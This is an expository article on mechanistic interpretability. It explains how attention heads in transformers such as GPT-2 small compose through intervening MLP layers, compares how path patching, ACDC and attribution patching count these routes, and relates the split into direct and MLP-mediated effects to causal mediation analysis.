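# How attention heads compose through the MLP layers between them

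## Heads, MLPs and the routes between them

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. They often explain a behaviour as a chain of attention heads in which the output of an early head changes what a later one does, which they call composition. In most models, one or more MLPs sit between the two heads, and the early head can affect the later one through those MLPs or by a route that bypasses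 them.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed most of the vocabulary for composition in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

### The residual stream and the attention head

At each token position, a transformer keeps a running sum of vectors called the residual stream. The sum starts as the token's embedding, the learned vector for that token. Every attention head and every MLP "reads" from the stream by taking the current sum as its input, and "writes" to the stream by adding its output to the sum. A vector that a head adds in layer 3 is therefore still part of the sum in layer 7, unless a component in between adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons cancel earlier outputs in this way, perhaps to free up space.

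An attention head has two jobs, and separate weights govern them: it determines which positions to draw on, and it determines what to carry over from them. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and multiplies the stream at each position $j$ up to $i$ by $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of query and key is the attention score for that pair of positions. A softmax function turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then takes a value vector $W_V x_j$ from each position, averages these vectors with the weights, and multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$:

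$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The matrices $W_O$ and $W_V$ appear only as a product, and so do $W_Q$ and $W_K$ in the attention score, which is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$ up to a constant factor. Each head can therefore be described by two matrices. The OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, determines what the head copies from a position and how it writes it. The QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, determines which pairs of positions get high scores. If the attention weights $A_{ij}$ are held at their values for a given prompt, the head's output is a linear function of the residual stream.

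The standard test model in this literature is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers of 12 heads, and its stream vectors have 768 entries. Each head works in 64 dimensions, so its OV and QK matrices are 768 by 768 but have a rank of at most 64. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so head 4.11 is head 11 of layer 4.

### Three ways for one head to affect another

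Call the earlier head the sender and the later head the receiver. The sender adds a vector to the stream at some position. The receiver has three matrices that take input from the stream, so there are three ways for that vector to matter:

- **Q-composition**: the sender changes the receiver's query, and so what the receiver looks for.
- **K-composition**: the sender changes a key, and so how well a position matches the receiver's query.
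- **V-composition**: the sender changes a value, and so what the receiver carries over from a position.

Q- and K-composition alter the receiving head's attention pattern. In V-composition, the pattern stays the same and the receiving head moves information that the earlier head has already moved, so the two act like a single "virtual attention head", the term used in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), following Elhage and colleagues.

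Induction heads are the best-known example of composition. An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If "Mary Smith" appeared earlier in the text and the current token is "Mary", the head raises the probability of "Smith". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the mechanism as two heads in different layers working together. The sender, a previous-token head, attends from "Smith" to the token before it and writes information about "Mary" into the stream at the position of "Smith". The receiver, which is the induction head itself, forms a query at the second "Mary" that matches positions whose preceding token was "Mary". The key at "Smith" carries that information, so the induction head attends to "Smith" and copies it. This is K-composition, and a single-layer model cannot do it because the key has to contain something that an earlier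 head wrote.

When nothing stands between the two heads, the weights alone describe the interaction. Suppose the sender $s$, at position $p$, attends entirely to position $j$. It adds $W_{OV}^{s} x_j$ to the stream at $p$. The receiver $r$, working at position $i$, computes its score for position $p$ from the new sum, and the score gains the term

$$x_i^\top \, W_{QK}^{r} W_{OV}^{s} \, x_j$$

The middle of this expression is one matrix, the product of the receiver's QK matrix and the sender's OV matrix. For an induction head, this matrix should give a high score when the tokens at $i$ and $j$ are the same, as the two occurrences of "Mary" are in the example. Elhage and colleagues checked this in a trained two-layer model by computing the eigenvalues of the corresponding token-to-token matrix. The eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive, as expected for a matrix that matches each token with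 itself. V-composition similarly gives the product $W_{OV}^{r} W_{OV}^{s}$. In Q-composition, the sender writes at the receiver's own position, and the product is $(W_{OV}^{s})^\top W_{QK}^{r}$.

Elhage and colleagues call such products "virtual weights". An analyst can compute them without running the model, and they are the same for every prompt except for their overall strength. The strength varies because the model applies layer normalisation to the stream vector before each head or MLP. This operation can be folded into the neighbouring matrices, except for a division by a number that depends on the vector.

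### What an MLP in between changes

Elhage and colleagues studied attention-only transformers of at most two layers, which have no MLPs, and called their poor grasp of MLPs "a major weakness". MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. The researchers added that less than the remaining third can be understood while ignoring MLPs, because many heads interact with them. They still expected some circuits in full-sized models to consist mainly of attention heads, and they reported that large models form induction heads as the small ones do, by K-composition with a previous-token head. Three months later, Olsson and colleagues found exact circuits so much harder to establish from the weights in models with MLPs that they defined induction heads by behaviour instead. Under their definition, any head that attends and copies in the right way on repeated random tokens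 counts as an induction head.

The difficulty lies in the form of the MLP. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix $W_{in}$, adds a constant vector, passes each entry of the result (each "neuron") through a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$m(x) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x + b)$$

(A further constant at the end makes no difference here.) In the original transformer from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. GPT-2 uses GeLU, a smooth variant.

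Now put one MLP between sender and receiver. Let $u$ be the vector that the sender writes and $x$ everything else in the stream at that position. The sender's presence changes what the receiver gets by

$$u + \big[\,m(x+u) - m(x)\,\big]$$

The plain $u$ travels along the stream, and the matrix product from before still describes its effect. The bracket is the MLP's response to $u$. If the MLP were linear, a fixed matrix $M$, the bracket would be $Mu$, and one could insert $M$ into the product. With a nonlinear MLP, the bracket also depends on $x$. Suppose $u$ raises the input of a single ReLU neuron by 2. If the rest of the stream puts that input at −5, the neuron's output stays at 0. If it puts the input at −1, the output rises by 1, and if it puts the input at 3, the output rises by 2. The weights alone therefore do not determine the effect of $u$. For any one prompt, an analyst can find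 a matrix that reproduces the bracket, but that matrix may not work for the next prompt.

This dependence on context also lets a model compute things that a product of matrices cannot. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) give an example in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers, with one attention block and one MLP per layer, on sequences from a set of Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. When the set was small, the model memorised the chains and learned to recognise which of them had produced a sequence. The first attention block fetched the previous state, the first MLP encoded the pair of previous and current states, and the second attention block averaged these codes over the sequence. If the code were linear, it would be a sum of one part for the previous state and one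 for the current state, so its average would record only how often each state occurs and not which state tends to follow which. The route from the first attention block to the second therefore has to pass through the MLP for the average to carry that information.

MLPs process information within a position, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) put it in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, and only attention moves it between positions. If no other head takes part, the sender's influence stays at the position where the sender wrote until the receiver reads it, and only MLP computations at that position can transform it on the way. For Q-composition, this is the position where the receiver forms its query. For K- and V-composition, it is the position from which the receiver takes its key or value.

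### Counting the routes

A *head-direct path* runs from a sender to a receiver without passing through any other head. The *residual-only path* is the head-direct path that also passes through no MLP. An *MLP-mediated path* is a head-direct path that passes through at least one MLP.

The last term helps prevent a common misreading. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small arrives at "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Their method, path patching, replaces a head's output with its value from another prompt, but only along chosen paths. They call one head's effect on another "direct" if it passes through no other heads, even if it passes through MLPs as well as residual connections. A direct effect in their sense is therefore a head-direct one, and the MLPs may contribute much of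 it or none. A diagram that shows only heads does not distinguish these cases. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a now common graph in which MLPs are also nodes, so routes through MLPs and routes that bypass them appear as different sets of edges.

A head-direct path can enter or skip each MLP between the two heads, so $k$ MLPs give $2^k$ paths. One of these skips every MLP and is residual-only, which leaves $2^k - 1$ MLP-mediated paths. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) makes the same argument for image-recognition networks, where each added block doubles the number of paths.

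In GPT-2 small, each layer's MLP comes after its attention heads, so a sender in layer $a$ and a receiver in layer $b$ have $b - a$ MLPs between them, including the one in the sender's own layer. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, picked out pairs of heads from this model that illustrate each type of composition. Head 4.11 is a previous-token head that supplies keys to the induction head 5.5. Head 3.0 detects that a token has occurred before, and head 7.9 reads this signal through its values. Head 9.9 copies a name to the output, and head 7.9 changes head 9.9's query to steer it away from the repeated name.

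| Sender → receiver | Type | MLPs between | Head-direct paths | Of these, MLP-mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.11 → 5.5 | K | 1 (layer 4) | 2 | 1 |
| 7.9 → 9.9 | Q | 2 (layers 7–8) | 4 | 3 |
| 3.0 → 7.9 | V | 4 (layers 3–6) | 16 | 15 |

In the example sentence, head 3.0 writes at the second "John", and all 15 MLP-mediated paths from there to head 7.9 run through MLPs at that token. Four of these paths pass through one MLP, six through two, four through three and one through all four. In GPT-2 small, 2,048 head-direct paths connect a head in the first layer to one in the last.

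Some models arrange their layers so that there are fewer MLPs between heads. In *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), attention and the MLP work in parallel on the same input, and the layer's output is $x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1(x)) + \mathrm{FF}(\mathrm{LN}_2(x))$, where FF is the MLP and LN is layer normalisation. The MLP in the sender's own layer never receives what the sender wrote, which leaves $b - a - 1$ MLPs between two heads, one fewer than in GPT-2's order. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) used the parallel arrangement at every size of *Pythia*, a family of open models that interpretability researchers often study. Two Pythia heads in neighbouring layers can therefore compose only along the residual-only path, unlike 4.11 and 5.5 in GPT-2 small. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, Merullo and colleagues found a head, 6.6, that acts on a name-copying head, 9.5, much as 7.9 acts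 on 9.9. Heads 6.6 and 9.5 have two MLPs and four head-direct paths between them, but would have three MLPs and eight paths if the layers followed GPT-2's order.

These figures count routes, but a route is not a separate share of the effect. In an attention-only model with fixed attention weights, each path adds its own term to a sum, and one can study the terms one at a time. With nonlinear blocks, the paths are nested. When Veit and colleagues write out a network of three blocks, the last term is $f_3\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))\big)$. The contributions of the earlier blocks are combined inside $f_3$ and cannot be separated algebraically. The effect of 7.9 through the MLP of layer 8 therefore depends on what it has already changed in the MLP of layer 7. A large number of paths also doesn't imply a large influence. In a 110-layer image network, most paths were about 55 layers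 long, yet most of the training gradient came through paths of 10 to 34 layers. The fifteen MLP-mediated paths from 3.0 to 7.9 could together matter less than the single residual-only path.

How much of the composition between heads is MLP-mediated therefore has to be measured, because what a task requires is a poor guide. When Gibson and colleagues trained a transformer on a larger set of Markov chains, it developed an induction head. They then cut the connections between components one by one, replacing what each carried with its average, and recorded how much the predictions changed. The induction head's queries, keys and values ran mainly through the first MLP, although a residual-only path would have sufficed.

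A single matrix product describes the residual-only path between two heads for all inputs, up to scale. The MLP's weights do not give a similar description of a path through the MLP, because the MLP's response to the sending head depends on the rest of the residual stream. Researchers have tried to get closer to one with transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP layer with individual units that are easier to interpret.

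## What path patching does with the MLPs in between

An analyst who cannot work out from the weights how an MLP responds to a head can still observe the response by running the model. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, does this by replacing the sending head's output with its value on another prompt and measuring how much the model's prediction changes. Later researchers have used the same name for procedures that treat the MLPs between two heads differently, so an arrow between two heads represents different sets of paths in different papers.

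### The IOI task and three of its connections

In indirect object identification (IOI), a model completes a sentence that names one person twice and another once. The correct answer is the name that occurs once, such as "Mary" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score (logit) for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences and scored the correct name higher in 99.3% of them.

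They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. In the example, duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads at the second "John" give a similar signal, using information about "John" that previous-token heads have written at "went", the word after the first "John". At the last token, "to", S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) pick up the signal from the second "John" and steer the name-mover heads away from that name. The name movers then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

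Three connections in this circuit give one example of each type of composition:

| Senders | Receivers | Type | Senders write at | MLPs between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Name movers 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Q | "to" | 1–3 |
| Duplicate-token heads 0.1, 3.0 | S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | V | second "John" | 4–8 |
| Previous-token heads 2.2, 4.11 | Induction heads 5.5, 6.9 | K | "went" | 1–4 |

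Wang and colleagues found these connections by working backwards from the output. They first patched every head's path to the logits, which identified the name movers. They then patched every head's path to the name movers' queries, and so on. They plot each head's effect and describe the effects of the heads above as significant drops in the logit difference. When they patched the paths from all four S-inhibition heads at once, the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John".

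Some of their other experiments give a better sense of scale. With all heads outside the circuit held at their average output, the logit difference is about 3.1. It falls to 0.24 when the four S-inhibition heads are also knocked out, to 0.60 when the duplicate-token heads are knocked out instead (including a weaker third one, head 0.10), and to 1.31 when the two previous-token heads are. These figures cover everything a group of heads does, not only its effect on the receivers in the table.

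To test what the V connection carries, the researchers also replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that implied a different position for the first "John". This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore seem to pass on mainly the name's earlier position, and very little about which name it was.

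### The four runs

Path patching needs two prompts. The original is an IOI sentence. The counterfactual uses the same template with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and the sentence has no obvious answer. To test a path from one sender to one receiver, Wang and colleagues run the model four times:

1. They run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store all activations (the intermediate values that the model computes).
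2. They do the same for the original prompt.
3. They run the original prompt again and freeze the output of every head at its value from step 2, except for the sender, which gets its value from step 1. The MLPs and layer norms are free to respond. They store the query, key or value that the receiver would now compute.
4. They run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the stored query, key or value, and let everything after it respond. The change in the logit difference, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts, is the score for the path.

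Step 3 determines what the score measures. If the swap changes the sender's output by $\delta$, the receiver's input changes by $\delta$ plus the MLPs' response to it. Other heads contribute nothing to this change, because they are frozen and add the same vectors as in the original run. If the analyst also froze the MLPs, the receiver's input would change only by $\delta$, so comparing the two versions can help separate the direct route from the routes through the MLPs.

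An arrow between two heads in Wang and colleagues' diagram therefore stands for all the head-direct paths between them. There are 256 such paths from head 0.1 to head 8.6. Arrows that end at the output work the same way, so the "direct" effect of name mover 9.9 on the logits can pass through the MLPs of layers 9, 10 and 11. Wang and colleagues left studying the MLPs more closely to future work, but they noted that the model fails at the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

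Wang and colleagues patched receivers in groups, so the score for head 3.0 measures its joint effect on the values of all four S-inhibition heads. It does not show how much of this effect goes through 7.9. The score also depends on everything after the receiver. A change in the keys of 5.5 has to pass through the S-inhibition heads, the name movers and more MLPs before it reaches the output, and other components may compensate for it. For example, when the researchers knocked out all three name movers, other heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%. A low score can therefore mean either that the sender hardly affects the receiver or that the rest of the model compensates for the change.

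### Other versions of the method

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the IOI analysis on 1,000 sentences in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. They found the same kinds of heads, including an inhibition head, 12.3, that affects the queries of mover heads such as 15.14. Like Wang and colleagues, they recomputed the MLPs, so a connection from 12.3 to 15.14 covers eight paths. The step-by-step account in their appendix could suggest otherwise, because it describes restoring every component after the sender except the receiver, which taken literally would freeze the MLPs. The main text and a later remark in the appendix make clear that they let the MLPs respond.

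Others do appear to freeze the MLPs. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025) applies path patching to a cross-encoder, a transformer that takes a search query and a document together and scores how well they match. Its procedure patches the sender, freezes "all other activations" and recomputes only the receiver. As written, this leaves only the direct path through the residual stream.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) also describe path patching as letting a patch affect only a single target component, and they recommend it for telling mediation from amplification. In mediation, component A affects C only through B. In amplification, A affects C directly, and B also takes input from A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Ordinary patching of A cannot distinguish the two, but path patching can, because only amplification has a direct connection from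 A to C. If A and C are heads and B is an MLP, however, this works only with B frozen. Under the IOI procedure, B responds to the patch, so path patching shows a connection from A to C in both cases.

Some papers do not make clear whether the MLPs were frozen during path patching. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) studied how GPT-2 Medium completes syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They found that head 11.10 suppresses the repeated middle term, B, and used path patching to trace its input to four induction heads in layers 5 to 7. They write that they froze "non-targeted activations" but not whether these include the MLPs. Six MLPs lie between head 5.8, one of the induction heads, and head 11.10, so the arrow between the two heads could stand for one path if the MLPs were frozen or 64 if they were not. A reader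 would have to check the code to find out.

At the other extreme, path patching can also freeze nothing between the two heads. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this approach, which it calls "total-effect path patching". The sender's change can then reach the receiver through other heads as well as MLPs, and the paper notes that a high score does not establish direct communication between the two. The scores are useful for ranking pairs of heads, but not as evidence of a head-direct path.

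### Letting the analyst name the paths

These versions each build in a fixed choice of paths. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the method so that the analyst makes the choice explicitly. They illustrate it with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, whose output is

$$f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ occurs four times here, once for each path from input to output. The analyst can treat the four occurrences as separate inputs, feed the original prompt to some and the counterfactual prompt to the others, and so change one path without touching the rest. To test the path through both layers, for example, one replaces only the innermost $x$:

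$$f_1\big(f_0(x') + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

A hypothesis in this framework is a list of important paths. The analyst gives all other paths the counterfactual input and checks whether the output stays close to the original. If it does, the listed paths are enough to explain the behaviour on those prompts.

The IOI procedure for a single receiver is a special case that gives the counterfactual input to every path that runs through the sender and then reaches the receiver without passing through another head. If the graph contains MLPs as separate nodes, the same framework can isolate the residual-only path or the path through one particular MLP. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that the available paths depend on how the analyst writes down the computation. An analyst can split a layer into heads, or a vector into its component in some subspace and the remainder, without changing what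 the model computes.

Their main experiment tested the textbook account of induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. In this account, the keys depend only on the previous-token head, and the queries and values depend only on the current token. It explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss (its prediction error), where 0% is as inaccurate as ignoring the heads altogether. Adding further paths raised the figure to 73.5%. The model had no MLPs, so the experiment did not test any path through an MLP. In their experiments on GPT-2, the researchers patched all paths through one head at a time and left the MLPs among the important components. Their method can test a path from a head through an MLP to another head, but they did not use it to do so.

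### Graphs in which MLPs are nodes

Automated methods usually start from a graph of the whole model and look for the edges that matter. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, ACDC. Its nodes are the MLPs and the attention heads, usually with separate query, key and value inputs. An edge connects each component to every later one, because they all share the residual stream. The algorithm works backwards from the output, one edge at a time, replacing the edge's value with its value on a corrupted prompt. If this changes the model's output distribution by less than a set threshold, the algorithm permanently deletes the edge.

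Conmy and colleagues write that "connectivity defines what is considered a direct or a mediated interaction". When ACDC corrupts the edge from 4.11 to the keys of 5.5, the key input of 5.5 includes the corrupted output of 4.11. The MLP in layer 4 still gets the clean output, so its contribution to 5.5 does not change. The edge between two heads is therefore the residual-only path, and "direct" has a narrower meaning in ACDC than in the IOI paper.

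Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, use the same kind of graph but estimate the effect of each edge instead of measuring it. Their method, edge attribution patching, gives an edge the score

$$(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $e$ is the vector that the edge carries and $L$ is the measure of performance. The score multiplies the change in the vector by the sensitivity of the output to such a change. Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model yield scores for all edges, whereas ACDC needs a new run for each test. The price is accuracy. On one task, the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variance in the measured effects. That comparison used a four-layer model without MLPs, so it does not show how well the estimate works for edges into or out of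 an MLP.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) still uses this convention. It recovers IOI circuits from a graph with 144 heads, 12 MLPs and 32,491 edges. With separate query, key and value inputs, 28,512 of these edges (88%) connect a head to a later head, and each represents a single path through the residual stream alone. Another 936 edges run from heads to MLPs, and 2,376 run from MLPs to heads. Any path between heads that passes through an MLP uses at least one edge of each of these two kinds.

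The following table compares the conventions.

| Method | Frozen | Recomputed | Meaning of an arrow between heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI path patching (Wang and colleagues; Merullo and colleagues) | All heads except sender and receiver | MLPs and layer norms, then everything after the receiver | All head-direct paths |
| Path patching in *Pathway to Relevance* | All other activations, as written | The receiver | Residual-only path |
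| Path patching by Kim and colleagues | "Non-targeted activations" | Not specified for MLPs | Residual-only or all head-direct paths |
| Total-effect path patching | Nothing | Everything after the sender | All paths, including those through other heads |
| General path patching (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | Depends on the paths chosen | Depends on the paths chosen | Whichever paths the analyst names |
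| ACDC | Nothing, but the patch changes only one input to the receiver | The receiver and everything after it | Residual-only path |
| Edge attribution patching | As in ACDC | Nothing, since a derivative replaces the patched run | Residual-only path, estimated |

### One arrow or two

The connection from 4.11 to 5.5 is the simplest case, because only the MLP of layer 4 lies between the heads. The two conventions draw its two routes as follows:

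| Route | IOI diagram | Graph with MLP nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-only | 4.11 → 5.5 | 4.11 → 5.5 |
| Through the MLP | 4.11 → 5.5 | 4.11 → MLP 4 → 5.5 |

The IOI diagram includes the route through the MLP in a single arrow between the heads, while the ACDC graph draws it as two arrows, one into the MLP and one out of it. If the whole effect ran through the MLP, IOI path patching would still show a strong connection between the heads, but ACDC would delete the direct edge between them. A reader who didn't know these conventions would think the two diagrams contradicted each other.

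But finding both edges of the longer route does not prove that the route matters. The edge from MLP 4 to 5.5 carries everything the MLP writes, including its response to the token embedding and to dozens of other heads. Head 4.11 might affect a part of the MLP's output that only some later head uses, while 5.5 depends on another part. ACDC graphs also often pool all token positions, so the two edges might matter at different tokens. Testing the route requires patching the path as a whole.

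The number of paths also grows much faster than the number of edges as MLPs are added. If $k$ MLPs lie between two heads, there are $(k+1)(k+2)/2$ edges among the heads and MLPs, compared with $2^k$ head-direct paths. For 3.0 and 7.9, there are 15 edges and 16 paths. For a head in the first layer of GPT-2 small and one in the last, there are 78 edges and 2,048 paths. Searching an edge graph therefore takes much less compute, but it gives less information about which combinations of MLPs carry the effect.

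Translating a circuit from one convention to the other requires guesswork. To use the IOI circuit as a benchmark, Conmy and colleagues joined every sender to every receiver in each pair of connected groups, and added all connections between these heads and the MLPs. The resulting circuit has 1,041 edges. Wang and colleagues had not tested which MLPs each head depends on, so many of the added edges might be irrelevant. An algorithm would score lower on this benchmark for correctly leaving out an irrelevant edge.

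### Reading a published circuit

Someone who wants to know what an arrow between two heads means should check the following points.

- Did the researchers freeze the MLPs or recompute them? The word "direct" does not answer this, and the details may be in an appendix or only in the code.
- Are the MLPs nodes in the graph? If they are, an arrow between heads leaves out the MLP-mediated paths, and one should look at the edges into and out of the MLPs as well.
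- Which input of the receiver did the researchers patch, at which token, and did they patch a single head or a group?
- Is a missing arrow a negative result? Wang and colleagues patched paths to the induction heads' queries and found no significant effect. They did not trace what affects the name movers' keys and values, because they expected little from them. The cutoff matters too. In the 2026 study of IOI circuits, the standard model needed 4,000 edges to recover 90% of its performance and 16,000 to recover 95%, so a modest change in the target can add thousands of arrows.
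- Which counterfactual prompt did they use? Patching reveals only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. The three-name sentences of Wang and colleagues remove the repetition altogether. Merullo and colleagues give an example that changes which of the two names is repeated, and a head that signals only that some name has occurred before would produce the same output for both prompts.
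- In which direction did they patch? Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and an MLP neuron responds to the two words together. Corrupting the head's output breaks the completion. Restoring only that output in a run on random words does not repair it, because the neuron also needs "Peace". Patching clean values into a corrupted run can therefore miss an MLP-mediated path that patching in the other direction finds, as Wang and colleagues did.
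- Did they evaluate the circuit in the same way as they found it? Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven papers and found that no two used the same combination of choices. They note that Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by patching paths but evaluated it by knocking out whole heads. The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference in that test. All the MLPs were still running, so the figure supports the choice of heads but gives no evidence about the routes between them.

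## Splitting an effect into direct and MLP-mediated parts

Path patching measures all head-direct paths together if the MLPs are recomputed after the patch, and only the residual-only path if they are frozen. Comparing the two results for the same pair of heads gives an estimate of how much of the effect goes through MLPs. A third version, in which only the MLPs receive the patched sender, tests whether the direct and MLP-mediated parts add up to the whole effect. They do at the receiver's input, but usually not at the model's output.

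### The paired measurement

Take a sender and a receiver with one MLP, $m$, between them, and freeze all other heads, as in the IOI procedure. The sender writes $u$ on the original prompt and $u + \delta$ on the counterfactual, and $x$ is the rest of the stream at that position. Write $\Delta m$ for the MLP's response to the patch, $m(x+u+\delta) - m(x+u)$. The three patched runs are:

| Run | Sender's output at the receiver | MLP's input | Change in the receiver's input |
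|---|---|---|---|
| MLP recomputed | $u + \delta$ | $x + u + \delta$ | $\delta + \Delta m$ |
| MLP frozen | $u + \delta$ | $x + u$ | $\delta$ |
| Only the MLP patched | $u$ | $x + u + \delta$ | $\Delta m$ |

For the last run, the analyst repeats the recomputed run but subtracts $\delta$ from the stream just before the receiver. Freezing components would not work here, because the residual-only path contains no component to freeze. If there are several MLPs between the heads, $\Delta m$ is the sum of the changes in their outputs.

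The change in the recomputed run is exactly the sum of the other two changes, because the stream is a sum. The same holds for the receiver's query, key or value if the analyst also freezes layer norm's divisor. This is a useful test of the code, because if the parts do not add up here, a head or a layer norm is probably unfrozen.

A query in GPT-2 small has 64 entries, so the analyst has to reduce it to one number in a way that keeps the parts additive. Attention scores before the softmax are suitable because they add, unlike the lengths of the changes. For the Q-composition of 7.9 with 9.9, one could use 9.9's score for "Mary" minus its score for the first "John", with the keys held fixed. For the K-composition of 4.11 with 5.5, one could use the score that 5.5's query at the second "John" gives to "went", with the query held fixed. For V-composition, one can project the receiver's output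 onto a fixed direction that a later component uses, with the attention weights held fixed.

If the MLPs matter, the analyst can find out which ones by repeating the recomputed run with one MLP frozen at a time. If freezing the layer 5 MLP shrinks the effect of head 3.0 on head 7.9, some of that effect depends on paths through that MLP.

### Natural direct and indirect effects

Statisticians study the same problem in causal mediation analysis, which asks how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; originally from 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. The *natural direct effect* of the drug is the change in recovery if patients take the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the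 drug. The *natural indirect effect* is the change if they don't take the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have with it.

Patching the sender corresponds to giving the drug, and the MLP's output corresponds to the aspirin. The run with a frozen MLP therefore measures the natural direct effect, and the run that patches only the MLP measures the natural indirect effect. These effects are hard to estimate in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but a model can process the same prompt again. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that path patching in general is a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect.

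To see when the two effects add up, let $Y(i, j)$ be the measured outcome when the receiver gets the sender's output $i$ directly and the MLP gets $j$, where 1 stands for the original output and 0 for the counterfactual one. Written as drops from the original run, the effects are:

$$\text{total} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,0)$$
$$\text{direct} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,1)$$
$$\text{indirect} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)$$

Pearl proved that the total effect equals the direct effect of a change minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the total is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. In a nonlinear model, the sum can differ from the total by an interaction term:

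$$\text{total} = \text{direct} + \text{indirect} - \text{interaction}$$
$$\text{interaction} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,1) - Y(1,0) + Y(0,0)$$

Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* that there are two valid ways to split the total effect into direct and indirect parts. One assigns the interaction to the direct effect and the other to the indirect effect, and they consider the choice somewhat arbitrary in many settings.

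### A constructed example

The following example is made up, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The receiver's query is a single number,

$$q = a + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + c - 1)$$

where $a$ is the sender's output and $c$ comes from the context. The first term is the residual-only path and the second is the path through an MLP with one neuron. Let $c = 1$, and patch $a$ from 1 to 0. The receiver divides its attention between two positions, one with score $q$ and one with score 0, so the first gets the weight $1/(1 + e^{-q})$.

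| Patched paths | $q$ | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.953 |
| Residual-only | 2 | 0.881 |
| Through the MLP | 1 | 0.731 |
| Both | 0 | 0.500 |

The query falls by 3 in total, 1 through the direct, residual-only path and 2 through the MLP. The direct share is one third, whichever path the analyst patches first.

Patching both paths lowers attention by 0.453. Patching the direct path alone lowers it by 0.072 and patching the MLP path alone lowers it by 0.222, which leaves 0.159 that can't be assigned to either path alone. This gap arises because the softmax is nearly saturated at $q = 3$, so either path can keep attention fairly high without the other, and most of the drop comes only after both have changed. The direct path's share of the drop therefore depends on the order of patching, and both orders give a correct figure. The share is 16% (0.072 of 0.453) if the analyst patches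 the direct path first, and 51% if the analyst patches it last, when attention falls from 0.731 to 0.500.

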